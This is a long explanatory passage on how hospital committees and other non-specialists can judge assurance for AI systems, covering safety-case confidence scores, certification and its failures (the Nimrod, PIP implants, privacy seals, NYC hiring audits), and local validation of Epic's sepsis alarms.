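A committee that cannot assess 506 parts may instead ask for a single number for the level of confidence in the top claim. Researchers have proposed many ways to calculate one. Typically, experts state how confident they are in each piece of evidence, and a formula combines their answers.

Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, examined twelve of these techniques. Most came with only a worked example that gave a plausible answer, and just two came with any empirical assessment. Graydon and Holloway reproduced the examples for ten techniques, then altered the arguments, often only slightly, to see whether the scores responded sensibly. For nine of the techniques, they found a case in which the score did not.

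A weighted average shows how this can happen. One of the twelve methods uses such averages, and another uses them inside a more complicated network. Suppose the vendor gives detection 60% of the weight in the alarm's case, and response and missed patients 20% each. Experts are 95% confident in detection and in missed patients. The chief nurse has just pointed out that the staffing assumption is false, so confidence in the response claim drops to zero:

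0.6 × 95% + 0.2 × 0% + 0.2 × 95% = 76%

The argument has collapsed, because an alarm protects no one if nobody answers it, yet an overall confidence of 76% sounds fairly good. Nešić, Nyberg and Gallina (2021), in *A probabilistic model of belief in safety cases*, describe the same fault in several of the more sophisticated methods, which can give a rather high score even when a crucial premise is known to be false. They also point out that experts may differ on what it means for a claim to be "true" or for evidence to "support" it, so their scores are not comparable.

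Multiplying the numbers solves the problem of the false premise, since anything times zero is zero, but it can also give a sound argument a low score. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to a fragment of an argument with only seven parts. Reaching 95% confidence in the whole fragment required 99.3% confidence in each part. With 95% confidence in each part, the total would be about 70%. A sound case with hundreds of parts could score close to zero, so the committee would learn little from a low score either. The multiplication also treats the parts as independent, and Barrett and colleagues note that arguments with several separate lines of support for one claim might fare better.

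Nešić and colleagues propose a method that calculates only the lowest reasonable level of confidence, and it gave sensible answers on the arguments on which the other methods had failed. This improves the arithmetic, but the result still depends on the numbers people enter. If none of the experts has thought of the leaked data, they will enter 95% for detection, and even a perfect formula will carry their mistake into the confidence it gives for the case's main claim.

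Graydon and Holloway therefore want much more testing before anyone uses such scores to decide whether a critical system should enter service. They also warn that decision-makers may trust a score too much because it looks like the result of a calculation. That danger is probably greatest for readers who cannot check the formula. A vendor's score can still be useful for comparison. For instance, the committee could ask how far it falls when the night shift has eleven patients per nurse. If it hardly falls, the committee has learned that the score barely depends on staffing.

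### The Nimrod that three organisations signed off

On September 2, 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in mid-air. All 14 people on board died. The British government asked the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave to investigate the wider causes, and he published *The Nimrod Review* in 2009. Fuel had most probably escaped and ignited on a very hot air duct. The duct and the fuel system had been dangerously close for decades, and a safety case finished the year before the crash should have exposed this.

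BAE Systems, the contractor, wrote the safety case. The Ministry of Defence project team responsible for the aircraft commissioned and accepted it, and the technology company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser. An outsider would have seen three organisations with plenty of engineers, apparently checking one another's work.

Haddon-Cave found that BAE Systems had left about 40% of the hazards "open" and about 30% "unclassified", and had not told its customer how much work remained. The Ministry's team did not read the reports carefully. QinetiQ had not read them at all and sent a poorly briefed representative to an important handover meeting, but still supported the sign-off. Haddon-Cave blamed a widespread belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for some thirty years. That belief led to confirmation bias in all three organisations, because people who held it saw the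 safety case as paperwork to complete, not as a search for dangers.

Working out how fuel could reach the duct took an engineer, but anyone who could read a table could have counted the open hazards and asked why the case was considered ready for approval. A lawyer could have asked the adviser which reports it had read. A chief nurse would recognise the "safe anyway" argument from colleagues who defend an old routine by saying that nothing has gone wrong yet. These questions would have revealed that nobody had finished looking for the fault, though not the fault itself.

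One disaster can't show how often safety cases mislead the people who rely on them. Inquiries also tend to follow crashes, so they miss the safety cases that led somebody to fix a dangerous duct in time. But the human failures would carry over to AI more easily than the engineering ones. A committee may relax when an AI vendor says two hundred hospitals already use its alarm, just as people relaxed because the aircraft had flown for thirty years.

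Haddon-Cave recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases", to remind people that their purpose is to find dangers. He also wanted them to be short, easy to understand and written in-house as far as possible. An operator that cannot understand its own safety case is unlikely to notice when its wards or aircraft no longer match what the case describes.

### Clinical safety officers in England

England's National Health Service (NHS) already requires something like an in-house case. It has one safety standard, DCB0129, for the makers of health software and another, DCB0160, for the organisations that deploy it. Under the 2018 versions, makers and deployers must each keep a hazard log and write a safety case report. A hospital can build on the maker's report, but it must consider the hazards of using the software in its own service.

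Each side must also have a clinical safety officer, a registered clinician with knowledge of risk management, who takes responsibility for this work. In the ward alarm example, the hospital's officer would be well placed to reject the staffing assumption, doubt that nurses will keep up their rounds, and add the missing hazard of false alarms. This makes sensible use of what hospitals know, and the officer benefits from writing a safety case as well as reading one.

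Clinical registration does not prepare an officer to ask how a developer divided its data. An officer who approves the alarm may therefore assess everything on the ward correctly but miss the leak between the training and test data. The officer could ask a data scientist to spend an afternoon reviewing only the detection evidence, which would cost far less than a full review. A hospital without a data scientist would have to borrow one, preferably from an organization other than the vendor.

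### One-page cases for the most powerful models

Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, have begun to use safety cases too. OpenAI announced in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it had introduced them, along with a review before a model moves from research to staff use and then to release. The executives and officials who make decisions about those models may know little about how the models work.

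Barrett and colleagues considered how to present a safety case to these readers, using the example of an argument that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk of helping people carry out cyberattacks. They suggest a "safety-case on a page" for some audiences, and a chart that separately rates the quality of the evidence and argument, scientific agreement, and confidence. Separate ratings are better than a single score because a reader can see when a well-built argument rests on poor evidence. They also want "unacceptable risk" defined precisely, perhaps in money or lives lost, which a non-specialist can judge as well as anyone.

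A summary's quality depends on what its writer chooses to keep. A one-page version of the alarm's case would surely include the 40,000 stays and the 90%, but might well drop the limit of six patients per nurse. The chief nurse would then not see the line she was best qualified to reject. A page of assumptions would probably be more useful to operators than a page of conclusions. Barrett and colleagues recommend testing summaries in randomised trials and keeping the people who designed them out of the evaluation.

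They also adapt Bloomfield and Rushby's sentencing statement. The evaluator would declare "I understand the system" and "I have actively explored doubts", and give reasons for each. Signing such a statement makes it harder to approve a case without reading it. But the Nimrod's reviewers signed off a case they had not read properly, so a committee should ask the evaluator which doubts they explored and what they found.

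The argument in a safety case can also be weak even when the conclusion is sound. The evaluation group METR, for example, agreed in October 2026 that the risk from Anthropic's models was probably low, but found the company's written argument inadequate. An executive told only that METR agreed would not know that its agreement depended on reasons outside the document.

Adler and Klaes (2022), in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, are less hopeful about generalist readers. They report on a workshop with experts from industry, accident insurers and standards bodies, and conclude that auditing a safety case for an AI safety function takes a high level of expertise in both safety and data science. Specialists in each field are scarce, and people with a rich background in both are "extremely rare". The workshop also found no objective criteria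 to ensure that different auditors reach the same verdict on the same case.

This is expert opinion, not a measurement of how auditors perform, but the leaked data are a good reason to take it seriously. Some numbers are also hard to interpret without knowing both safety engineering and data science. Adler and Klaes write that the strictest level in traditional safety standards allows a safety function to fail at most about once in 10,000 demands, while models for common classification tasks are wrong in between one in ten and one in 1,000 cases. A data scientist might not know that anyone requires the stricter figure, which a safety engineer might accept as routine.

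Adler and Klaes's example of a factory camera suggests that operators can still contribute. An infrared camera detects workers by their body heat, so a claim that it always detects them depends on what they wear. A foreman knows that cold-store staff wear thick insulated jackets, but the camera's designer may not. Adler and Klaes want suppliers, manufacturers and operators to build one connected case, in which each passes on the assumptions that the next must satisfy. Suppliers may resist because they want to protect trade secrets, but they can tell the factory which jackets will hide a worker from the camera without revealing their model's design.

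## What does a certificate tell someone who cannot check the work behind it?

A hospital without a data scientist can rely on one who works elsewhere. A certifying body examines the product or the company and issues a certificate, so the buyer reads one page instead of sixty. The hospital's committee then has to judge the certifier instead of the vendor's evidence.

### Who stands behind the page

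The requirements for a certificate usually come from a standards body. The best-known standard for AI is ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023 by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). ISO leaves certification to certifiers, mostly private companies, whose auditors visit a vendor, compare what they find with the standard and issue the certificate. An accreditation body, such as UKAS in Britain or ANAB in the United States, checks the certifier. It reviews the certifier's files, watches its auditors at work and lists the standards for which it considers the certifier competent.

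A certifier can be accredited for one standard but not another, and a company with no accreditation can still issue a professional-looking certificate. A lay reader can look for the accreditation body's mark and check that the certificate appears in a public register.

This chain is new for AI. ISO and the IEC published ISO/IEC 42006, their requirements for certifiers of AI management systems, only in 2025. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert et al., 2026) describes standard training and accreditation for AI auditors as "nascent".

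Suppose the vendor of the ward alarm has both an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and FDA clearance. The committee can find out the following without any technical knowledge:

| | ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | FDA clearance |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | How the company manages AI, at the sites and for the activities listed | One device, for a stated use |
| Version | None; models can change under the same certificate | The device as submitted; significant changes need a new clearance or a plan the FDA has already authorised |
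| Yardstick | Requirements for policies, roles, risk assessments and records | Substantial equivalence to a device already legally on the market |
| Issuer | A private certifier | A government agency |
| Who pays | The vendor | The vendor, through a fee, and taxpayers |
| Expiry | Usually three years, with yearly visits | None |

People misread the subject line of a certificate more often than any other. A vendor can keep excellent records, hold every meeting the standard requires and still sell an alarm that misses 30% of deteriorating patients. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor would check that the vendor has a procedure for testing its models, and would probably look at a few test records. The standard doesn't require the auditor to find out whether the vendor split its data by hospital stay instead of by patient, which was the hidden flaw in the alarm's safety case. If the certificate's scope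 is "scheduling software, Austin office", it may not cover the team that built the alarm.

Kim and colleagues want assurance to cover both how a system is built and the results, because either alone gives an incomplete picture. They accept the common view that good processes lead to better systems, but add that proving it would take long studies across several fields. Until someone does those studies, a management certificate gives an operator a modest reason to think well of a vendor, but it is weak evidence for any particular figure about the vendor's alarm.

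FDA clearance does concern the alarm itself, but the agency's reviewers work from data that the company submits.

### How much should a certificate change your mind?

A certificate is worth something only if sound products get it more often than unsound ones. The useful number is a ratio:

P(certified given sound) ÷ P(certified given unsound)

The odds that a product is sound, once you have seen its certificate, are your earlier odds multiplied by this ratio. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio below 1 lowers them, which means the certificate is evidence against the product being sound.

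If 80 of 100 alarms are sound, the starting odds that an alarm is sound are 4 to 1. A strict certifier approves 90% of the sound alarms and 10% of the unsound ones. A lax certifier approves 95% of the sound alarms and 90% of the unsound ones.

| Certifier | Sound alarms certified | Unsound alarms certified | Ratio | Odds after | Share of certified alarms that are sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
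| Strict | 72 of 80 | 2 of 20 | 9 | 36 to 1 | 97% |
| Lax | 76 of 80 | 18 of 20 | 1.06 | 4.2 to 1 | 81% |

Without a certificate, the committee would have been right to think that 80% of the alarms were sound. The lax certifier's certificate raises that to only 81%, but it looks the same on the vendor's website as the other certifier's.

The calculation so far assumes that every vendor applies, but vendors choose whether to apply, and those with poor products may want the certificate more. Suppose there are 1,000 alarms, 800 of them sound, and a certifier passes 90% of the sound alarms it tests and 40% of the unsound ones. If every maker applied, 90% of the certified alarms would be sound. But suppose only 160 makers of sound alarms apply, because the others already sell on their reputation, along with 120 makers of unsound ones. The certifier then passes 144 sound alarms and 48 unsound ones,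 so only 75% of the certified alarms are sound, compared with 80% of all alarms on the market. A certified alarm is then less likely to be sound than one picked at random, even though the certifier passes sound alarms more often than unsound ones.

### Website seals

Economists call this adverse selection, and it has happened with privacy seals, the small logos that online shops put beside their registration forms to reassure customers. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) examined these seals using an independent measure of how the sites behaved. The data came from SiteAdvisor, a company on whose advisory board Edelman sat. Its software gave every web form a separate email address and counted the junk mail that followed. It also installed the programs that sites offered and looked for spyware.

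Among roughly half a million popular sites, Edelman found that 5.4% of those with a seal from TRUSTe, the best-known issuer, were untrustworthy by SiteAdvisor's tests, compared with 2.5% of those without one. The odds that a site was trustworthy were about 0.45 times as high if it had the seal, so someone who knew nothing else about a site should have trusted it less on seeing the seal. Sealed sites were still more likely to be untrustworthy when Edelman looked only at sites with forms or downloads, which have more ways to fail the tests.

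Some of the mismatch arose because TRUSTe's rules dealt mainly with privacy policies, and sites largely vouched for their own policies. The rules set no limits on spyware or on how much email a site could send. Edelman thinks SiteAdvisor's tests are the fairer measure because customers seem to take a seal as a general sign of good conduct.

TRUSTe (2006) rejected Edelman's conclusion, replying that 12% of applicants did not earn certification and that every certified site had to make changes first. These figures show that TRUSTe did some work, but they can't settle the dispute, because a certifier that turned away 12% of applicants at random would have a ratio of 1. Edelman also reported that TRUSTe had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and had not required any member to change anything as a result. TRUSTe's terms also forbade users to rely on its certifications.

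None of the 28 sites that TRUSTe had certified by January 1998 were untrustworthy by SiteAdvisor's later measure, but 3.4% of its 1,554 certified sites in January 2006 were. Careful companies gave the seal a good reputation, and less careful ones could then buy it. Early AI certificates may also go to careful developers, so a committee shouldn't assume that later holders are as careful.

A rival seal, BBBOnLine, required a detailed evaluation of each applicant and did better, with a ratio of about 2.4. That result rests on three untrustworthy sites among 287, and four more would have eliminated the advantage. BBBOnLine also had a backlog of applicants, reported only 631 certificates and later closed the program to new applicants. Strict certification takes time, which may be a problem for hospitals that want a choice of certified products.

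An ISO/IEC 42001 audit requires much more than a privacy seal did, so the 0.45 figure does not apply to AI. But like the companies that sought privacy seals, AI vendors choose whether to apply, and they pay the certifier.

### The wrong gel

A certificate can be accurate about a product's design even if the product sold doesn't follow that design. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, made silicone breast implants. TÜV Rheinland, a large German certifier, was its notified body, meaning an organisation that an EU government designates to assess products before their makers can sell them. TÜV Rheinland approved PIP's quality system in 1997 and the design of its implants in 2004. The approved design specified a medical gel from the company NuSil.

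From October 2002, PIP filled many of the implants with a cheaper gel of its own. TÜV Rheinland inspected PIP 13 times between 1997 and January 2010 without finding a breach, according to *Prothèses mammaires PIP défectueuses*, a report in the French medical newspaper Le Quotidien du Médecin. France's health products agency discovered the fraud when it inspected the factory in March 2010. By then PIP had sold nearly a million implants, and the newspaper reports 400,000 victims.

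PIP's purchasing records contained evidence of the fraud. The company hid its purchases of the unapproved gel but did not falsify its records for NuSil gel. In 2004 it bought no NuSil gel, yet made about 20,000 implants that were supposed to contain it. TÜV Rheinland's auditors had inspected the purchasing department. The Cour de cassation (2023), France's highest civil court, agreed with the lower court that the mismatch was an obvious anomaly and justified an unannounced visit. Such a visit would have exposed the fraud, since employees hid the unapproved gel only when they knew an audit was coming. Someone who knew nothing about silicone could have compared the gel purchases with the number of implants made, but a surgeon who had only the certificate could not see either figure.

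In *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023), TÜV Rheinland says its role was to check the manufacturer's procedures, "not to test the final products", and points out that the criminal courts found it to be a victim of PIP's fraud. The EU's Court of Justice partly supported this view in 2017, ruling that notified bodies such as TÜV Rheinland had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records, but had to take all necessary steps once there were signs that a device might not comply. The Cour de cassation applied that rule and upheld the finding that TÜV Rheinland had failed in its duties of control, care and vigilance.

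The lower court had held TÜV Rheinland responsible for harm from April 2001, before the fraud began, and the Cour de cassation sent the question of compensation to a court in Lyon. The women had relied on the certificate for years, and some were still disputing its worth two decades later. In the earlier ruling, reported in the Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence's *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon* (2021), the judges accepted 13,456 claimants but rejected 6,205 whose papers did not establish that they had the certified model. The version named on a certificate can therefore determine who has a claim when something goes wrong.

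An AI vendor can sell something other than what the certifier examined without meaning to deceive anyone, because it can retrain the model and keep the name. So a hospital should ask the certifier for the exact version it examined and ask its own IT department which version is running.

### Bias audits in New York

New York City was the first place to require audits of commercial hiring software. Under Local Law 144, an employer may use an automated tool to choose among candidates only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the audit. The city began enforcing the law on July 5, 2023, according to the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *DCWP AEDT FAQ*.

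In *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators looked up 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18 and the required notices to job seekers from only 13. Nobody can say how many of the others broke the law, because each employer decides whether the law covers its tool. The law covers software only if its output outweighs every other factor in a decision, overrides human judgment or is the sole basis for the decision. Two employers could therefore use the same tool and only one would need an audit. Employers also had a reason to withhold an unflattering audit, since publishing it could invite a discrimination lawsuit.

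The audits calculate an impact ratio, which is the rate at which the tool selects people from one group divided by its highest rate for any group. If it selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. US regulators traditionally treat anything below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an audit could be lawful even if the tool selected 50 of 100 men and 5 of 100 women.

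For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours collecting every such audit they could find, 116 in all. They found audits for about 2% of the 500 largest American companies. In 53% of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8. The law lets auditors pool data from many employers, so a company can publish an audit with little or no data on its own applicants. Some auditors used invented test data instead, and at least one drew the applicants' scores from a random-number generator.

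Missing data were even more common. In 83% of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants. Adding 50 people of unknown sex to the example shows why this matters. If all 50 were women whom the tool rejected, it selected 40 of 150 women, and the ratio falls from 0.8 to 0.53. If all 50 were women whom it selected, the ratio rises to 1.2. Gerchick and colleagues ran this calculation on the published audits and found that 70% of the ratios could fall below 0.8 in the worst case. They acknowledge that the worst case is unlikely, and when they assumed that the missing applicants resembled the known ones, the figure was 28%.

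A job seeker could have noticed several gaps in these audits. In 86% of the audits, Gerchick and colleagues could not find the date the employer first used the tool, although the law requires employers to disclose it, and in 62% they could not tell which jobs the tool was for. Where version numbers were missing, they could not tell whether last year's audit covered the same software. One auditor rated tools "passed" even when it lacked demographic data for most applicants, and the researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

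*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) reports that the law leaves the auditor to decide how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it, and doesn't specify whether the audit covers the tool alone or the whole hiring decision. *Auditing Work* (2024), based on interviews with 16 experts and practitioners, concludes that the law failed to create an effective auditing regime.

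City officials who had to check the audits did little better than job seekers. The department reviewed the audits of 32 companies and found one problem. State auditors later reviewed the same set and found at least 17 potential problems, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). This is one of the few measurements of how well a public body reads assurance documents about AI. The poor result may reflect procedure more than ability, since the officials had a workbook for the task and a city technology office to consult, and used neither. The department has since agreed to most of the state's recommendations.

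### What readers think an audit covers

Local Law 144 required companies only to publish some ratios for their hiring software, but some news outlets reported in 2023 that it made them prove the software was free from racial and gender bias. Accountants see the same kind of mistake with financial audits and call it the expectation gap. An auditor who approves a company's accounts gives reasonable, not absolute, assurance that they contain no major errors, but many readers take the approval to mean that the company is healthy or that the auditor has searched for every fraud.

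Brenda Porter measured the gap in New Zealand in *An Empirical Study of the Audit Expectation-Performance Gap* (1993). She attributed about a third of it to unreasonable expectations, half to standards that demanded less of auditors than the public could reasonably expect, and the remaining 16% to auditors who fell short of the standards. Readers were therefore only partly to blame, since they had often assumed that auditors did reasonable checks that no standard required, much as a patient might assume that whoever certifies an implant looks inside one.

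Longer explanations on a certificate may not help readers much. Anna Gold, Ulfert Gronewold and Christiane Pott tested such explanations in *The ISA 700 Auditor's Report and the Audit Expectation Gap* (2012). German auditors, financial analysts and students read either a bare audit opinion or a full report that explained what auditors and managers are each responsible for. The analysts and students expected more of auditors than the auditors thought they should, and the explanations did not narrow that gap. An explanatory paragraph on an AI certificate would probably do no better. A committee might learn more by asking the certifier, "What could be wrong with this alarm that you would not have noticed?"

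### AI certification at the end of 2026

The EU's AI Act has the most elaborate system on paper, but its main duties, which apply to "high-risk" AI, are not yet in force. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that a regulation amending the Act took effect on July 27, 2026. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a page from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, says the duties now start on December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems in listed fields such as employment and education, and on August 2, 2028 for AI inside products that already have their own EU safety laws. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* says one reason for the delay was to give companies the technical standards before they must meet the requirements.

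Under the Act as adopted in 2024, developers of most stand-alone high-risk systems assess their own systems, including AI used as a safety component in the supply of water, gas or electricity. The main exception is biometric identification and similar uses, where a notified body must take part unless the developer has fully applied official standards. AI in a medical device is assessed through the same process as the device, which generally involves a notified body for all but the lowest-risk products.

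A finished system carries the same CE mark, the manufacturer's sign that a product meets EU law, whether the developer assessed it alone or an outside assessor, called a notified body, took part. A utility could easily mistake the mark on a grid controller for an outsider's approval when it records only the developer's opinion of its own work. If a notified body took part, its four-digit identification number follows the mark.

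In the United States, FDA review leaves out many of the tools built into health records, and the Joint Commission's AI certification covers hospitals, not products. The certification grew out of the Commission's partnership with the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group of health systems and technology companies. In September 2025 the two published guidance on topics including governance, monitoring and staff training. A hospital that follows this guidance should be better at choosing an alarm.

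For the most capable general-purpose models, people disagree about who should be allowed to act as an evaluator. In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019), Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield proposed that governments license private regulators and require AI companies to buy oversight from one of them. The government would set the required outcomes and could withdraw the licence of a regulator that failed to deliver them. Clark later co-founded Anthropic, which circulated a draft bill in the US Congress in 2026. Under that draft, evaluators would not need a licence, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026). Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress, and Anthropic promised to rewrite another part of the draft, on overriding state laws.

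Licensing evaluators gives the government a licence it can revoke. Without licensing, only reputation separates a strict evaluator from a lax one, and the developer picks whichever it prefers. But a licence does not guarantee a good evaluator. TÜV Rheinland was officially designated, and its certification still failed PIP's customers. A licensing office set up today would also have to decide who is competent in a field with few settled methods, and it might shut out small research groups that find faults the big auditing firms miss.

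### The case for certifiers

Given these failures, it makes more sense to improve certification than to have each hospital do the work itself. If 300 hospitals each borrowed a data scientist for an afternoon to examine the same alarm, they would spend 150 working days asking the same basic questions. One certifier could examine it much more deeply in 30 days and share the answer. It could also sign a confidentiality agreement and see training data that no vendor would show to 300 customers. Kim and colleagues also stress that many organisations lack the resources to design their own way of evaluating AI. Without a certificate, a small independent hospital would often have no expert check at all.

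The harder problem is keeping the certifier honest when the vendor pays. Edelman suggests making certifiers liable when they carelessly approve a bad applicant, because they currently earn a fee only for approvals. He also suggests publishing the complaints they receive. Liability has drawbacks, since certifiers would charge more or refuse difficult cases, and the PIP litigation shows how slowly it can work. But certifiers that expect to pay for their mistakes have a reason to make checks such as comparing PIP's gel with its implants.

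Spot checks have better evidence behind them. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors routinely reported figures just below the legal limit when the true ones were higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent other people to repeat some of the measurements. The auditors became 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories cut their pollution.

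The researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment can't show how much the spot checks achieved alone. Measuring smoke is also easier than judging an AI system, because a second team with the same instrument should get about the same number. The method would work better for claims that somebody can measure again, such as an alarm's sensitivity on a fresh set of patients, than for claims about how well a company manages risk. EU law has moved in this direction since the PIP scandal by requiring notified bodies to visit medical device manufacturers unannounced at least once every five years.

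A hospital cannot reassign auditors, but it can ask a certifier who pays it, whether anyone repeats its tests, how many certificates it has withdrawn, and whether it accepts liability towards people who rely on its certificates. From the answers, the hospital can roughly tell which row of the strict-and-lax table the certifier belongs in. Even a certifier in the top row will have examined the alarm elsewhere, on other patients, and will not know that this hospital's night nurses have eleven patients each.

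## Can an operator test the claim on its own site?

A certifier examines the alarm at another hospital, but an operator can also produce evidence through local validation, which means measuring a system's performance on the operator's own data and in its own setting. This can expose faults that the committee would not have found by reading documents. In the safety case with the leaked data, the ward alarm caught only 70% of deteriorating patients who were new to it, not the claimed 90%. This hospital's patients are all new to the model. If the hospital ran the alarm silently on 5,000 stays and 100 of those patients deteriorated, the alarm would catch about 70, with a 95% interval of 60% to 78%. The committee would know that the 90% was wrong for its wards, even if no member had heard of data leakage.

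### The steps, and who can do them

| Step | What clinicians or engineers need to know | What a statistician needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the outcome and the pass mark | What counts as a failure, how many alarms staff can answer, how many misses are acceptable | How many cases the test needs |
| Run the system in shadow mode | Whether data reach it as they would in real use | Very little |
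| Compare its output with what happened | How to settle doubtful cases | How to put a margin of error on each rate |
| Examine subgroups | Which groups might fare worse, and why | Whether a gap is bigger than chance would produce |
| Keep monitoring | What has changed on the site, and who may switch the system off | How large a drop should trigger a review |

The committee has to set the pass mark before the trial because people are easily satisfied with whatever result they get. Suppose it decides that the alarm must catch at least 80% of deteriorating patients and sound no more than five times a day. Over six months the alarm sounds about three times a day but catches only 70%, so it fails. Without a pass mark, a committee that had spent six months on the trial might well decide that 70% was good enough.

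In shadow mode, the system runs on live cases and its output is recorded but hidden from staff, because their response to an alarm would affect the test results. If they treat a patient early and the patient stays well, a useful alarm looks like a false one. Showing staff the alarms can also make the system look more accurate than it is. Researchers often count a patient as having sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, only if a doctor ordered antibiotics and a laboratory culture. An alarm that prompts those orders helps create the cases it is then counted as predicting.

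Nurses don't see the alarm in shadow mode, so that test cannot show whether a nurse with eleven patients will reach the bedside within 15 minutes. To find out, the hospital would need a live trial on one or two wards after the alarm has passed in shadow mode.

### The Epic sepsis model

The best-documented case of local validation concerns a sepsis alarm from Epic Systems, the record-software company that also made the deterioration index in the opening section. Epic released the alarm in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals turned it on. Epic reported an AUROC interval of 0.76 to 0.83 from three sites, but no single value, according to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*.

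In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan then checked the alarm against 38,455 stays at their own hospital. The AUROC was 0.63. At a threshold within Epic's recommended range, the alarm sounded for 181 patients in every 1,000 stays. Of those patients, 22 had sepsis. The alarm missed another 44 patients with sepsis, so it caught 33% of cases. Doctors had already noticed many of the 22. The alarm flagged a patient whose doctors had not given antibiotics in time in only 7% of sepsis cases.

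The meta-analysis pooled three studies with 922,754 patients or stays and got an AUROC of 0.65, so the low score was probably not just one hospital's bad luck. It attributed 99.7% of the variation between results to real differences rather than chance. Epic therefore could not have reported one figure that was true for every hospital, and a hospital could learn its own only by measuring it.

Part of the trouble was how Epic had built the model. It used antibiotic orders as an input, so its score could rise after a doctor had already suspected an infection. Epic had also defined sepsis by billing codes instead of clinical signs. A doctor on a hospital committee could have objected to both choices without knowing any statistics, but only if Epic had disclosed them.

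Epic released a second version in 2022, with a different kind of model and an option to tune it to each hospital's past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 stays and emergency visits in four health systems with nine hospitals in total. They set each system's alarm threshold to catch 60% of the sepsis cases in the analysis.

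| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Score at which 60% of cases are caught | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of patients with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the analysis | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

This time the vendor's claim held up. Epic had told the researchers in a video meeting that its own tests gave AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.86, and two of the four systems exceeded that range. The new version also outperformed the old one in all four. These results would have been enough for a hospital that wanted only to check Epic's number.

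The rest of the table would matter more on a ward. Michigan needed a threshold of 14 to catch 60% of cases, so it would catch far fewer with Emory's threshold of 37. MetroHealth had the best AUROC but a lower positive predictive value than Oregon, where sepsis was more than three times as common. At Michigan, the alarm flagged about 50 patients a day, and about seven of them went on to meet the definition of sepsis. Whether that is tolerable depends on what a nurse has to do for each flagged patient.

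The last row is easy to overlook. Epic advises against using scores from the first hour of a visit if the patient has no blood count yet, so Wong and colleagues left out patients who met the definition of sepsis in that hour but had no blood count. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. The alarm gave a usable warning in 60% of the remaining 70%, or about 42% of all Michigan's cases. An emergency nurse would know how long blood counts take at night and could predict whether their hospital would have the same problem.

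These results came from live use, so the alarm may have influenced the orders that defined sepsis. Wong and colleagues would have preferred to test both versions silently, but the hospitals already depended on sepsis alarms for care. They found that sepsis rates stayed about the same after the change, which suggests that the alarm's effect on those orders was small. Hospitals that have never used an alarm can more easily run a test free of this influence, but only before they switch the alarm on.

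### One alarm, two scores

Tufts Medicine, a group of three hospitals near Boston, tested the second version of Epic's sepsis model by running it in shadow mode for eleven weeks in 2024, without tuning it to local patients. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) analysed the 31,951 hospital stays in two ways.

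The usual method counts each patient once. For a patient who developed sepsis, the researchers took the highest score in the eight hours before it began, and for everyone else the highest score of the whole stay. This gave an AUROC of 0.86 and six false alarms for every true one. They then counted predictions instead of patients. For every hour of every stay, they took the highest score from the past two hours and checked whether sepsis followed in the next eight. The AUROC fell to 0.62, with 24 false alarms for every true one.

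The model and the patients were the same in both analyses. Counting patients makes the alarm look better because it ignores false alarms that sounded long before a patient's sepsis began, and because patients without sepsis usually go home sooner, which leaves less time for false alarms. Counting predictions is closer to what nurses experience, although the result depends on the choice of an eight-hour window. Wong and colleagues also counted predictions and got higher AUROCs, 0.75 to 0.85 with a 12-hour window. Their hospitals had tuned the model, which may explain part of the difference. A committee should therefore state in its pass mark whether patients or predictions are counted, or the vendor can choose whichever gives the better result afterwards.

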